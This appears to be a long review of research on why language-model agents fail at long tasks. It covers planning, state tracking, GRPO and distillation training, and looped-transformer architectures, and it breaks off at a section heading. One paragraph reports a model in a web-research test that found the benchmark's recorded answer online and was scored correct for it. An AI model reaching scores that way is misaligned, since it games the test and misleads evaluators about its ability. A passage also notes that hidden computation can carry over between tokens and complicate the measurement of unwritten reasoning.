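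These results date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the frontier models of 2026. Newer tests of a similar kind exist, however. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The instructions supplied the procedure and software tools did the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next, and a single wrong digit would make the result wrong.

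On the provider where the model worked best, 34 runs produced a fingerprint and 21 were right, which implies a step accuracy of about 99.75% for runs that finished. Another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, although some were development runs the researchers abandoned. Even so, the successful runs show that a transformer without looped layers can track an exact state through nearly 200 dependent actions when it has the plan.

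To separate arithmetic errors from errors in carrying the state, Pai and Xian also replaced the arithmetic tools with a second copy of the model. Correcting all the arithmetic did not fix a run in which the main model had passed on a wrong number. The most common mistake was in reordering the four numbers at the end of a round. Several failed runs skipped from round 39 to round 48.

Success collapsed when the harness deleted the model's reasoning from the context between calls. Moving exactly the same text into the model's visible replies did not help, and those runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. In the running sum, by contrast, deleting old reasoning did no harm and may have helped. This is probably because each message in the running sum contains the next instruction, while the MD5 agent has to keep track of which round it is in and which call comes next. The failure of the relocated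 text suggests that gpt-oss also relies on its reasoning being in the same place as in training.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) are more pessimistic about long reasoning. They gave twelve models puzzles that require finding a series of moves to turn one arrangement into another. Accuracy fell below 50% when the shortest solution had between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model. The models solved 17% to 42% of the puzzles with a chain of thought alone and 76% to 94% with tools. Fine-tuning on solutions of the ideal length raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which the researchers take as support for an architectural ceiling.

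Their mathematical model extends the compounding formula to an error rate that rises with each step. For GPT-4o they estimate a rise of about 0.001 per step. Even if the rate started at zero, the chance of reaching step *m* without an error would be roughly

exp(−0.001 × *m*(*m* + 1) / 2)

or 95% at 10 steps, 63% at 30 and 16% at 60. A small rise in the error rate can therefore do a lot of damage on a long task, even when the early steps are flawless.

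The case for an architectural limit is weaker. The models in this test had to find the moves as well as track their effects, so some failures may have come from poor planning. In theory, a transformer that writes down each arrangement can follow any number of moves. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b went far beyond 31 steps when given the plan. Fine-tuning may have failed for reasons unrelated to the network's design.

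### Supplying the plan, the state or a shorter history

Because Sinha and colleagues always supply the plan, their test can't show how much planning matters. Rakhsha and colleagues made the plan one of the things they could switch on and off. They built three small worlds in which a program can work out the best move at any moment:

- **ListWorld:** The agent removes elements from a list until it matches a shorter target list. It must work from left to right.
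- **TreeWorld:** The agent searches a branching tree for a node with a given value. It sees the nodes below a point only after asking for them.
- **GridWorld:** The agent crosses a square grid to reach a goal on a limited budget. Each move costs one unit, and stepping into a hole costs three more.

ListWorld is harder than it looks because removing an item shifts the positions of the items after it. Take the list [7, 3, 9, 4, 8] and the target [3, 4, 8]. Counting from zero, the unwanted 7 and 9 are at positions 0 and 2. Once the agent removes the 7, the 9 moves to position 1. An agent that still uses position 2 deletes the 4, which belongs in the target, and cannot put it back.

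The planning and state oracles each add a hint to the context at every turn. A third intervention, history pruning, deletes the record of earlier turns and leaves only the state oracle's summary of the current state. The agent needs that summary once the history is gone, so pruning is possible only when the state oracle is on. This gives six configurations: no help, plan, state, plan and state, state with pruning, and all three together.

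The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Thinking mode was off, but the agents wrote some reasoning before each action. On the longest tasks, agents could choose a best move more than 60% of the time and still almost never succeed. At 60% accuracy, an agent would get ten moves in a row right only 0.6% of the time.

Most kinds of help raised the success rate in most settings, but their value depended on the world:

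| World | Most useful help | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | History pruning | The state oracle also helped; the plan added little |
| TreeWorld | State oracle | None that stood out as much |
| GridWorld | Planning oracle | The state oracle did little; pruning lowered success |

The rules of the worlds explain much of this. In ListWorld, the agent can compare the two lists to see what to remove, so planning is easy and the hard part is knowing the current positions. In TreeWorld, the agent often has to go back to unexplored branches, so it needs to know which ones remain. According to the GridWorld prompt, the agent receives its updated position after each move, so the state oracle mostly repeats what the agent already has.

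When larger models were given longer tasks so that all models started with similar success rates, the planning oracle helped small and large models about equally, while the state oracle helped larger models more. Pruning helped the 4B and 8B models and hurt the 14B and 32B models on average. In ListWorld, however, it helped every size of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and hurt only the much larger GPT-4o.

The larger models' greater gain from the state oracle could come from the size of the model, the length of the task or both, because the larger models had longer tasks. Longer tasks leave more history to track and more opportunities to lose track of it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that bigger models are worse at state tracking than at planning.

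The effects of pruning are also hard to interpret. Pruning deletes old mistakes and distracting text, which should help a model prone to self-conditioning, but it also deletes the agent's earlier reasoning, including any plan it had formed. Larger models may make better use of that reasoning and so lose more without it.

The planning oracle overlaps with state tracking too. At each turn it computes a good next subtask from the true state, so an agent that follows the hint no longer has to remember which areas it has explored or how far it has come. Part of the apparent benefit of planning may therefore come from the oracle tracking state for the agent. The overlap is smaller when the agent must still work out more of the state itself, such as the current position of a list element.

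### Choosing a step by looking ahead

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the running-sum test by giving the agent the state and leaving it to choose the steps. The agent answers questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links things such as films, people and places. To find where a film's director was born, it might follow a link from the film to the director and another from the director to a town. The software shows the agent which links are available and where they lead. It also guarantees that a route to the answer exists, so the agent can't fail because of missing information.

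They compared four ways to choose a link:

- **Step by step:** The agent takes the link with the best immediate score.
- **Beam search:** The agent keeps the eight best partial routes, ranked by the same immediate scores.
- **Lookahead:** The agent simulates two steps from each link before choosing.
- **FLARE:** The agent simulates 16 routes of up to three steps, has a language model compare whole routes and uses the results to revise its estimate of the next step. It takes one step and then plans again.

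FLARE is the researchers' own method. They also identified traps, links that look attractive at first but lead away from the answer, and recorded when each agent first strayed from all of the best routes. The first three columns of figures show averages over three sets of questions. The last column shows accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions, the set with the lowest scores, averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks.

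| Strategy | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The first choice accounted for much of the difference between strategies. They performed about equally well when the researchers forced every agent to begin with a correct link, and all failed when the researchers forced every agent into a trap. These results are better evidence than the trap rates, which are partly circular because a trap by definition has a high immediate score and the step-by-step agent always takes the link with the highest one.

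Looking ahead could also make up for a smaller model. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o when GPT-4o chose step by step in five of six comparisons, and nearly tied in the sixth (58.1% to 58.2%). FLARE uses more computation, about 21,000 tokens per question. But a larger token budget barely helped the step-by-step agent, so how FLARE uses computation matters as well as how much it uses.

Better immediate scores cannot always replace looking ahead. Suppose action *a* scores slightly higher than action *b*, but *a* leads to no reward and *b* leads to a reward of *M* one step later. An agent that looks only at the score takes *a* and gets zero, however large *M* is. Beam search fails in the same way if enough high-scoring dead ends fill its list of routes. An agent that simulates what follows each action picks *b*.

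Limited lookahead has a similar weakness. If each reward comes just after the last step the agent can simulate, it will miss the rewards on a long task again and again. With a task of *H* steps, a lookahead of *k* steps and a maximum reward of *R* per step, Wang and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst case is at least

*R* × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks two steps ahead on a 31-step task can therefore miss ten full rewards. These are worst cases, and most real tasks give some earlier sign of progress.

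The study's broad claim, that reasoning is not planning, depends on how it defines reasoning. Wang and colleagues treat a reasoning agent as one that picks the action with the best immediate score. A model with a long chain of thought can instead consider several actions, predict the consequences of each and revise its first choice. The experiment shows that choosing without looking ahead works badly, but not that a model is unable to look ahead in its written reasoning.

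### Why the tests find different bottlenecks

Each study finds its main problem in the part of the task that it leaves to the model:

| Study | What the model receives | What the model has to do | Main difficulty found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | The plan and all the facts | Look up numbers and maintain a total | Execution, which includes state tracking in their definition |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | The plan, the state, both or neither | Everything the oracles do not supply | Depends on the world and the model |
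| Wang and colleagues | The state, the available moves and where they lead | Choose a route | Failure to look ahead |

The running-sum test could not have found a planning failure because the model never has to choose what to look up, and the knowledge-graph test could hardly have found a state-tracking failure because the software does the tracking. Only Rakhsha and colleagues varied both kinds of help with the same models, and they found that whether planning or state tracking was the bottleneck depended on the world. This makes the other two results compatible, since they came from different tasks and an agent can be limited by planning in one task and by state tracking in another.

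Some of the disagreement is about definitions. If state tracking counts as a skill separate from execution, the running-sum and TreeWorld results point to the same weakness.

Task length also affects which problems a test reveals. Most of the knowledge-graph questions need between one and four links. An agent with 99% step accuracy would complete four steps without a slip 96% of the time, so occasional slips have little effect on the results, while a bad first choice can ruin the whole attempt. Over 200 steps, the agent's chance of avoiding a slip would fall to 13%. The same model will therefore tend to show planning problems on a short test full of misleading choices and execution problems on a long test with obvious ones.

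### How far the results carry

These tasks are all much simpler than the work people give to agents. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their sum is necessary for long real tasks but not sufficient. In real work there may be several good plans, and an agent can often notice a mistake and undo it. The researchers did find patterns like self-conditioning in recorded runs of web and household agents, though they had to judge these cases by hand.

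*LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data-analysis sessions, gives some evidence that the same weakness matters outside toy worlds. The agents' main problem was knowing which information still applied. Errors specific to long sessions made up 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The largest group of these errors came from wrong intermediate results that spread to later turns. Choosing or restoring the wrong version of the analysis was also common, and forgetting earlier information was less common.

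The oracle tests also depend on the model using the hints it is given. If the model ignores a hint, its score won't improve, which makes it look as though it didn't need the hint. Rakhsha and colleagues found that models did worse when the worked examples in the prompt used a different format from the help the models would receive.

In Serval's ledger experiments, the model's count went wrong within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before every record. Adding the correct count before each message prevented every error. With neutral text of the same length instead, 19 of 20 runs went wrong. The extra length therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although the reminder's wording may have contributed along with the number itself.

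A reminder that appeared only once was much less reliable. In 5 of the 15 runs that needed it, it had no visible effect, and the model carried on from its own wrong count. Because a model can ignore information it is given, a large gain from an oracle is good evidence that the missing information mattered, but a small gain is only weak evidence that it didn't. The large benefit of the state oracle in TreeWorld is therefore more informative than the small benefit of the planning oracle in ListWorld.

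A different objection applies to adding up many numbers in one turn. The order of addition doesn't matter, and a constant-depth circuit can add a whole list at once, so a future model could learn this shortcut and score well without getting better at following steps in order. The version with one word per turn avoids this because the model has to give each total before it sees the next word.

Sinha and colleagues answered the objection by replacing the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices, whose product does depend on their order. Models that had to answer immediately could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again increased the length models could handle. This confirms that written reasoning helps on a task where order matters. But it is little evidence about the limits of a fixed number of layers, because the models failed on a problem too small for depth to be the obstacle. Multiplying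 two such matrices takes only eight multiplications and four additions, which a constant-depth circuit can do.

The age of the models is the hardest limitation to work around. Rakhsha and colleagues used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. They tried thinking mode but left it off because token limits reduced performance. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and models from the GPT-4o generation. Since thinking mode removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, the benefits of pruning or of a supplied state could be quite different in a current reasoning model.

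Newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event has to trigger the next. On one of its tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (run in the Claude Code harness) fell to about a fifth of their short-task scores at 13 steps. Astra declined less in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the harness also affects the decline. The benchmark doesn't include tests that give models the correct plan or state, so it can't show whether the decline comes from planning or execution.

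One comparison in Wang and colleagues' lookahead study suggests how newer models may have improved. On ALFWorld, a text-based set of household tasks, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3% of the time. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any external search, a difference of less than one task out of 200. Training may therefore have taught the agent to do much of FLARE's lookahead in its own reasoning.

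## Training experiments: planning learned without a change of architecture

The ALFWorld agent apparently learned to look ahead through training, without a new network design. Outsiders can't use commercial models to find out how much planning can be learned this way, because they don't know what text the developers used. A model that completes a 12-step task may have planned it, or its training data may have included a nearly identical task. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch in invented worlds, where they control every example.

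### Writing down the route to the goal

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) built three crafting worlds, themed on alchemy, livestock and electronics. The model gets a target item and an inventory that includes a few useless items, and it combines items until it has made the target. The prompt doesn't list the recipes, so the model has to learn them in training.

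To make a Star Elixir, for example, it needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, and it has neither. A Ruby Matrix takes Nymph Gel and Quartz Solution. Nymph Gel takes a Mithril Nugget and a Sylph Thread, both of which are in the inventory. The right first action is to combine these two, which is three recipes away from the target. Short tasks take one to five actions, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine to 13.

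Every model was a 12-layer transformer with about 100 million parameters. One version learned to output only the next action. Another learned to first work back through the recipes in writing, noting which ingredients it had and which were missing. This change in the training text raised average success from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks, by 39.3 percentage points on medium-length tasks, and by 45.8 points on long ones.

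It's less clear what the text contributed. The writing model also did far more serial computation, producing about 223 tokens per action compared with about 30 for the other model. And the text both breaks the goal into sub-goals (planning) and checks them against the inventory (state tracking). Men and colleagues call the combination a world model, meaning knowledge of how actions change the state. They did not train a version that wrote only the sub-goals or only the inventory, which would have separated the effects of planning and state tracking.

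### Single steps and a few long examples

A model trained only on short tasks completed 89.8% of short tasks, 0.4% of middle tasks and no long ones. Success on 90% of short tasks, which have one to five steps, implies a step accuracy of roughly 95% to 97%. Under the compounding formula, a model with that accuracy should complete about three quarters of the middle tasks.

So in this world, reliable single steps were not enough. But the steps did not all require the same amount of planning. To choose the first action of a long task, the model had to trace the recipes further back than it had ever practised, even though the action itself was as simple as any other.

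Adding 5% of the available middle tasks, or about 2% of all the training examples, sharply raised success on middle tasks, to 45.1%. Long tasks were harder to learn. Adding 5% of the available long tasks raised the share that the model solved at least once in eight attempts from 2.7% to 11.5%, and with half of them its average success reached 74.8%.

The model trained on 5% of the long tasks succeeded on only 41.6% of middle tasks, while the model trained on no long tasks succeeded on 87.7%. A few extra examples don't obviously explain such a drop, so results may vary a lot between training runs.

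### Learning from outcomes and learning from a teacher

Men and colleagues then compared two ways of improving a model that has already had its basic training. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, who use it too, give the formula. It works like this:

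1. The model attempts the same task several times. In the crafting worlds, success scores 1 and failure 0.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
3. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within a limit on each change.

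If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If a failed attempt contained eight good actions and one bad one, training makes all nine less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which happens 92% of the time for a model with a 1% success rate.

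The other method, on-policy distillation, uses a teacher:

1. The student model attempts the task itself.
2. At each token, the teacher reads the same text so far and gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. The algorithm measures the gap between the student's probabilities *p* and the teacher's probabilities *q* as the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible tokens.
4. It adjusts the student to shrink the gap at every token.

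If the student gives a wrong ingredient a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the gap is about 0.75. The gap is zero when their probabilities match. The student therefore gets feedback on the token where it went wrong, even if the whole attempt fails.

Men and colleagues first trained models on data with different shares of poor examples, most of which showed ingredients being picked without planning. They then trained the models with GRPO or distillation, using only alchemy tasks. The table gives average success, in percent, across all three worlds and all task lengths.

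| Poor examples in earlier training | Before | After GRPO on short / middle / long tasks | After distillation on short / middle / long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 79.4 / 79.0 / 79.2 | 77.6 / 77.9 / 78.2 |
| Half | 26.1 | 36.2 / 39.6 / 38.5 | 42.7 / 41.4 / 41.3 |
| Two thirds | 15.2 | 22.6 / 14.9 / 13.6 | 33.6 / 34.1 / 33.8 |

Distillation and GRPO both helped the model when half the examples it had seen were poor, but neither helped when all of them were good. Distillation gave the higher average, but GRPO left more variety in what the model tried. The share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 44.0% to about 54% with GRPO and to about 47% with distillation.

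When two thirds of the examples were poor, GRPO worked only on short training tasks. In some of the harder settings, the model's parameters hardly changed at first, as one would expect if nearly every attempt in a group failed.

The comparison with GRPO is a bit unfair, because the teacher already solves every task, while GRPO's only training signal is whether an attempt succeeded. A developer training the strongest model has no such teacher for the hardest tasks. The developer can still train specialist models and combine them, and Men and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 among the models built this way.

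Developers can also give credit for partial progress without a teacher model. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, reward segments of an attempt using one reference solution per task. On extremely hard mathematics problems, this method improved performance, while rewarding only the final answer did not. Chen and colleagues think training in general is moving towards such step-level credit as tasks get longer.

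### What the student takes from the teacher

A teacher model can pass on a way of planning without having any knowledge of the student model's task. In one experiment by Men and colleagues, a teacher with knowledge only of alchemy scored 0% on livestock tasks but raised its student's success on middle livestock tasks from 34.9% to 52.6%. The student already had the livestock recipes, and it seems to have learned to use its better ways of planning more often.

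Recipes transferred badly from teacher to student. When the teacher had learned different but equally valid alchemy recipes, the student's success on middle alchemy tasks fell from 13.0% to 6.1%, whereas a teacher with matching recipes raised it to 42.2%. The mismatched teacher still improved the student's performance in the other two worlds. Men and colleagues conclude that both GRPO and distillation mainly strengthen planning habits that a model already has, and that the model has to learn the facts in earlier training.

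That may be too strong a claim about reinforcement learning in general. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes an artificial grammar in which a program can check every step a model takes. Reinforcement learning first made the basic steps more reliable. Later the model began to use valid shortcuts that combined several steps into a single action, although no such single actions had appeared in its training. The shortcuts let it finish hard problems within its token budget.

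*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that language models improve in a similar order, first at calculation and formatting and later at strategy. If this is typical, a single training run may first make each step more reliable and then improve planning.

### Recording the state after every action

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested whether any planner would do better if it wrote down the state as it went along, as the crafting results might suggest. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on two standard puzzles. In Blocksworld the model rearranges stacks of three to five blocks, and in Logistics it flies packages between cities. It has to write the whole plan at once.

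They used three kinds of training plan. Some came from a planning program that looks for short solutions (they call these optimal). Others were random walks, in which a program makes random legal moves and the final state is used as the goal. The rest were random walks that never returned to an earlier state. For each kind, they trained one version on actions alone and another on actions with the new state written after each action. The table shows the percentage of plans for unseen puzzles that reached the goal.

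| Training plans | Blocksworld, actions only | Blocksworld, with states | Logistics, actions only | Logistics, with states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97 | 75 | 100 | 5 |
| Random walks without repeats | 99 | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| Optimal plans | 100 | 92 | 99 | 98 |

Writing the state never helped, and in two cases it made results much worse. The 5% result is the most informative because it shows good state tracking with bad planning. In that case, 97% of the plans contained only legal moves and only 3% contained a wrong state, but the model still failed to deliver the packages.

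Writing states isn't necessarily harmful. The extra text makes each training example longer, and when Emami and colleagues added more random-walk plans, the average success of the models that write states rose to 97%. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) proposes predicting the result of a whole series of actions at once, and reasoning only about what changes, to keep one wrong state from causing errors in later ones.

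The crafting model probably did better because its text starts from the goal and works back to something the model can do now. The text in Emami's experiment records what the last action did, without relating it to the goal. If that is the reason, much of the 45.8-point gain on long crafting tasks came from planning, although Men and colleagues describe it as world modelling. This is a guess, because the experiments also differ in model size, type of training and task length.

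### A record inside the network

A planner that writes only actions might still keep track of the state internally. To test this, Emami and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's internal numbers. The probes distinguished legal from illegal next actions almost perfectly from about the middle layers upwards. They could also detect whether the robot arm was holding a block, but they did poorly on which block was on top of which, so the planners had recovered part of the state at best.

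A second test checked whether a planner gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. Planners trained on random walks did so for about 80% of Blocksworld plans. Those trained on optimal plans did so for 9%, even though they reached the goal every time.

The ranking reversed on larger puzzles. With six blocks, planners trained on random walks never reached the goal, while those trained on optimal plans reached it 59% of the time. Planners can learn from random walks which moves are legal, but they get little practice in heading for a distant goal. The walks were also only two to five moves long, so planners trained on them may have struggled partly because the new puzzles took more moves. The legality probes still worked well on these puzzles, so a good internal record does not guarantee good plans. Emami and colleagues did not alter the internal record to see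 whether the plans changed, so it isn't known whether the planners use it.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, give better evidence that learning about the state can help even when the model doesn't write it down. They added a second training target to GRPO, which was to predict how the environment would respond to each action. After training, the agent writes no predictions and uses no extra computation. On the ALFWorld household tasks, the added target raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.6% to 80.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

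That result avoids the problem of comparing 223 tokens with 30, but it doesn't show whether planning or state tracking improved, because knowing what an action does helps with both. An agent can use that knowledge to update its record after an action or to decide whether to take one.

(A different change to the training did more for the small model. GIGPO, a variant that assigns credit to actions differently, reached 87.6% with no prediction target.)

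### Plans with an expected outcome

Deng and colleagues applied the combination of planning and state tracking to more realistic tasks. In what they call simulative planning, their model writes plans that give the current state, the next action and its expected outcome, sometimes followed by further actions and outcomes. The planning is also self-regulated, meaning that the model decides at each turn whether to write a plan.

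The experiment started with Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved thousands of problems and then added plans in the new format to its successful attempts. Qwen3-30B was trained on these attempts, then for 200 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. With the same tools, its average score on 11 tests of mathematics, science, data analysis and web research rose from 53.1% to 71.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, scored 73.2%.

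So a fixed architecture left room for an 18-point gain. The ablations suggest that the plan format accounts for little of it. These scores come from a sample of 330 questions, each attempted three times:

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full format, before GRPO | 66.6 |
| Plans as ordinary text, without the state-action-outcome structure | 65.2 |
| A plan required at every turn | 65.2 |
| No shortening of plans for web tasks | 65.3 |
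| DeepSeek's original reasoning, with no plans added | 65.3 |
| Plans only, without free-form reasoning | 46.8 |
| Full format, after GRPO | 72.8 |

Removing simulated planning lowered the score by 1.4 points, and so did making the model plan every time. Differences that small could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points if the 990 attempts are independent. The model scored almost as high when it simply copied DeepSeek's reasoning as it did with the full format. Removing the free-form reasoning lowered the score by nearly 20 points, but it also cut the number of reasoning tokens by three quarters, so the drop could come from the change in the kind of reasoning, the amount, or both.

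The format looked more valuable with a smaller model, but the two versions compared had been trained differently. After 400 steps of GRPO, an 8-billion-parameter version using the format scored 56.2%, against 47.6% for the same base model reasoning freely. Only the version using the format had first learned from a stronger model's examples. When both kinds of training data came from the same stronger model, the format's advantage before any GRPO was between 1.2 and 3.5 points.

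GRPO made the 30-billion-parameter model's plans 22.8% longer on average, with the largest increase in science tasks (32.7%) and the smallest in web tasks (20.9%). The model planned only slightly more often. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned to plan further ahead, and they attribute the smaller change in web tasks to the difficulty of predicting what a page will contain.

The change in plan length is smaller than the percentages suggest. Plans of two or more steps went from 5.3% of turns to 14.9%, and about 71% of turns still had a one-step plan. The training data had also cut web plans to at most two steps, which may partly explain the smaller increase there. Most importantly, nobody repeated the GRPO training with plan length held fixed, so longer plans may have caused some of the six-point gain or may have been a side effect of whatever caused it.

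Another difficulty with web tasks is that a model can find the test's answers online, as happened in one of the paper's own examples. The task was to find how many non-native crocodiles were found in Florida over two decades, and the model counted seven in a government database. Its plan included a further check, and that search turned up a page showing the test's recorded answer, six, which the model gave instead. Deng and colleagues present this as planning ahead to verify a result, which it is in a way, but the model's answer was scored correct because it had found the answer key.

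### The missing comparison with a different architecture

None of these experiments changed the network, so they can show that training is enough for large gains but not how those gains compare with what a new architecture would bring. The crafting model that writes only actions would be a good model to test this on, because it has to trace the recipes back within 12 layers, with no written notes. If running those layers several times closed most of the 45.8-point gap on long tasks, extra internal computation could replace written planning. If it didn't, the written text must help in some other way, such as by giving the model a record to consult.

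Even a clear answer there would come from a 100-million-parameter model and tasks of at most 13 steps with fixed recipes. Agents' real tasks can run to hundreds of steps, and the rules are often unknown at the start, so a shortage of layers might matter more or less than it does in the crafting worlds.

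## Architecture experiments: models that loop their layers or carry a recurrent state

Several research groups have trained looped transformers and compared them with ordinary ones. Their models are small by current standards, with at most a few billion parameters, and the tests are mostly school mathematics, exam questions and short programs. A looped model usually beats an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. But it also does more computation, and using that computation for extra layers or more training data might have helped as much.

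### How recurrent depth works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. It produces each new token as follows:

1. Two opening layers convert the text so far into lists of numbers, *e*.
2. The model fills a working state with random numbers.
3. A core of four layers takes in *e* and the working state and produces a new working state. The model repeats this step *T* times.
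4. Two closing layers convert the final state into a probability for each possible next token.

The model therefore applies 2 + 4*T* + 2 layers, which is 8 with one loop and 132 with 32 loops, the average during training. The number of parameters never changes. The core has 1.5 billion of them and the rest of the model has 2 billion, so each token takes about as much computation as in an ordinary model with

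2 + 1.5 × *T*

billion parameters. That is 3.5 billion with one loop and 50 billion with 32.

The core receives *e* again in every loop, because otherwise the result would depend only on the starting state. During training, the number of loops varied at random so that the model would learn to work with few or many.

A model with a looped design may still fail to benefit from its loops. Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before the one that worked. In the first, the model ended up with the same internal state for every token. In the second, it learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well with one loop and with 32.

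Looped models can also fail because their internal numbers grow out of control. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced this to a multiplication that every loop repeats. If we leave out the transformer layers themselves, each loop changes the state like this:

new state = *A* × old state + *B* × *e*

If *A* multiplies part of the state by 1.1 on each loop, 32 loops multiply that part by about 21. The Parcae design keeps every multiplier in *A* below 1. It trained successfully at all five learning rates the researchers tried, while the standard looped design succeeded only at the lowest.

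### Sharing the attention cache between loops

Attention lets a layer use information from earlier tokens. The model stores this information as numbers in an attention cache so that it doesn't have to process those tokens again. A looped model normally stores a separate set of numbers for each loop, so its cache grows in proportion to the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

Loops can share a cache to save memory. Geiping and colleagues give each token a fixed number of slots and reuse them in rotation. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token with five slots:

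1. For the first token, loop 1 writes to slot 1, and loop 6 later overwrites it.
2. For the second token, loop 1 reads slot 1 and receives numbers that have already been through five loops.
3. The model runs five more loops before loop 6 overwrites the second token's slot 1, which the third token can then read.

The chain of computation grows by five loops with every token, so after 100 tokens it can be about 500 loops long, even though no single token went through more than ten. This can't happen if each loop has its own cache, because loop 1 then reads only what loop 1 stored.

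Cache sharing therefore lets information pass from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next without going through the written token. Unwritten computation can then keep building up over a long answer even if the number of loops per token is limited, so anyone measuring opaque serial depth would have to keep counting from one token to the next.

Sharing a cache between loops seems to do little harm. With four slots, Geiping's model scored 5.86 on a conversation test, compared with 5.63 with the full cache. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested sharing in Ouro, a pair of four-loop models from ByteDance and several universities. When the smaller Ouro model kept only the last loop's cache while writing its answer, it solved 78.9% of the grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, the same as with all four caches. Keeping only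 the first loop's cache cut this to 18.7%. The model still needed all four caches while reading the question.

Neither group trained its model with a shared cache or tested whether a longer hidden calculation could carry over from token to token. Information can pass between tokens through the cache, but it isn't known whether these models pass anything useful that way.

### More loops with the same parameters

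Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens of the same data, this model solved 1.8% of GSM8K problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. The two had the same number of parameters, but the looped model used about 14 times as much computation per token.

The looped model led by only 2.2 percentage points on the harder set of science questions in the ARC test, but by 7.4 on SciQ, which mostly requires recalling scientific facts. These two results fit poorly with the researchers' report that looping helped most on harder tasks.

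By the end of training, the looped model solved 34.8% of GSM8K problems with 32 loops and none with one loop. It also benefited from more loops when the prompt was longer. On the ARC questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50. This may matter for agents, which work from long contexts, although these examples were only exam questions.

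Parcae has the same kind of advantage. With 1.3 billion parameters and eight loops, it scored 28.4 on Core, an average over many standard language tests, compared with 25.5 for an ordinary transformer with the same parameters and data. Parcae loops the middle third of its layers, so eight loops take about 3.3 times as much computation. A 770-million-parameter Parcae model nearly matched the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model while using less memory, but it needed roughly twice the computation per token.

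Ouro's best-known results compare models that differ in parameter count, computation per token and amount of training data. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model beat the base version of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K (78.9% to 72.9%) and on MATH500, a set of competition problems (82.4% to 59.6%), but lost on MMLU, a broad exam that relies more on knowledge (67.4% to 73.2%). With four loops, the smaller Ouro model does about as much computation per token as a 5.6-billion-parameter model. But it trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and Qwen3-4B on 36 trillion, so by a rough count Ouro used about 40% as much training computation.

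The training data could explain the mathematics results too, because Ouro's later training stages contained a lot of mathematics and code, including questions with worked solutions. The comparison also looks less favourable to Ouro on some harder tests. Its 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning version solved 64.7% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while Qwen3-8B solved 73.0%.

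### The same computation in separate layers

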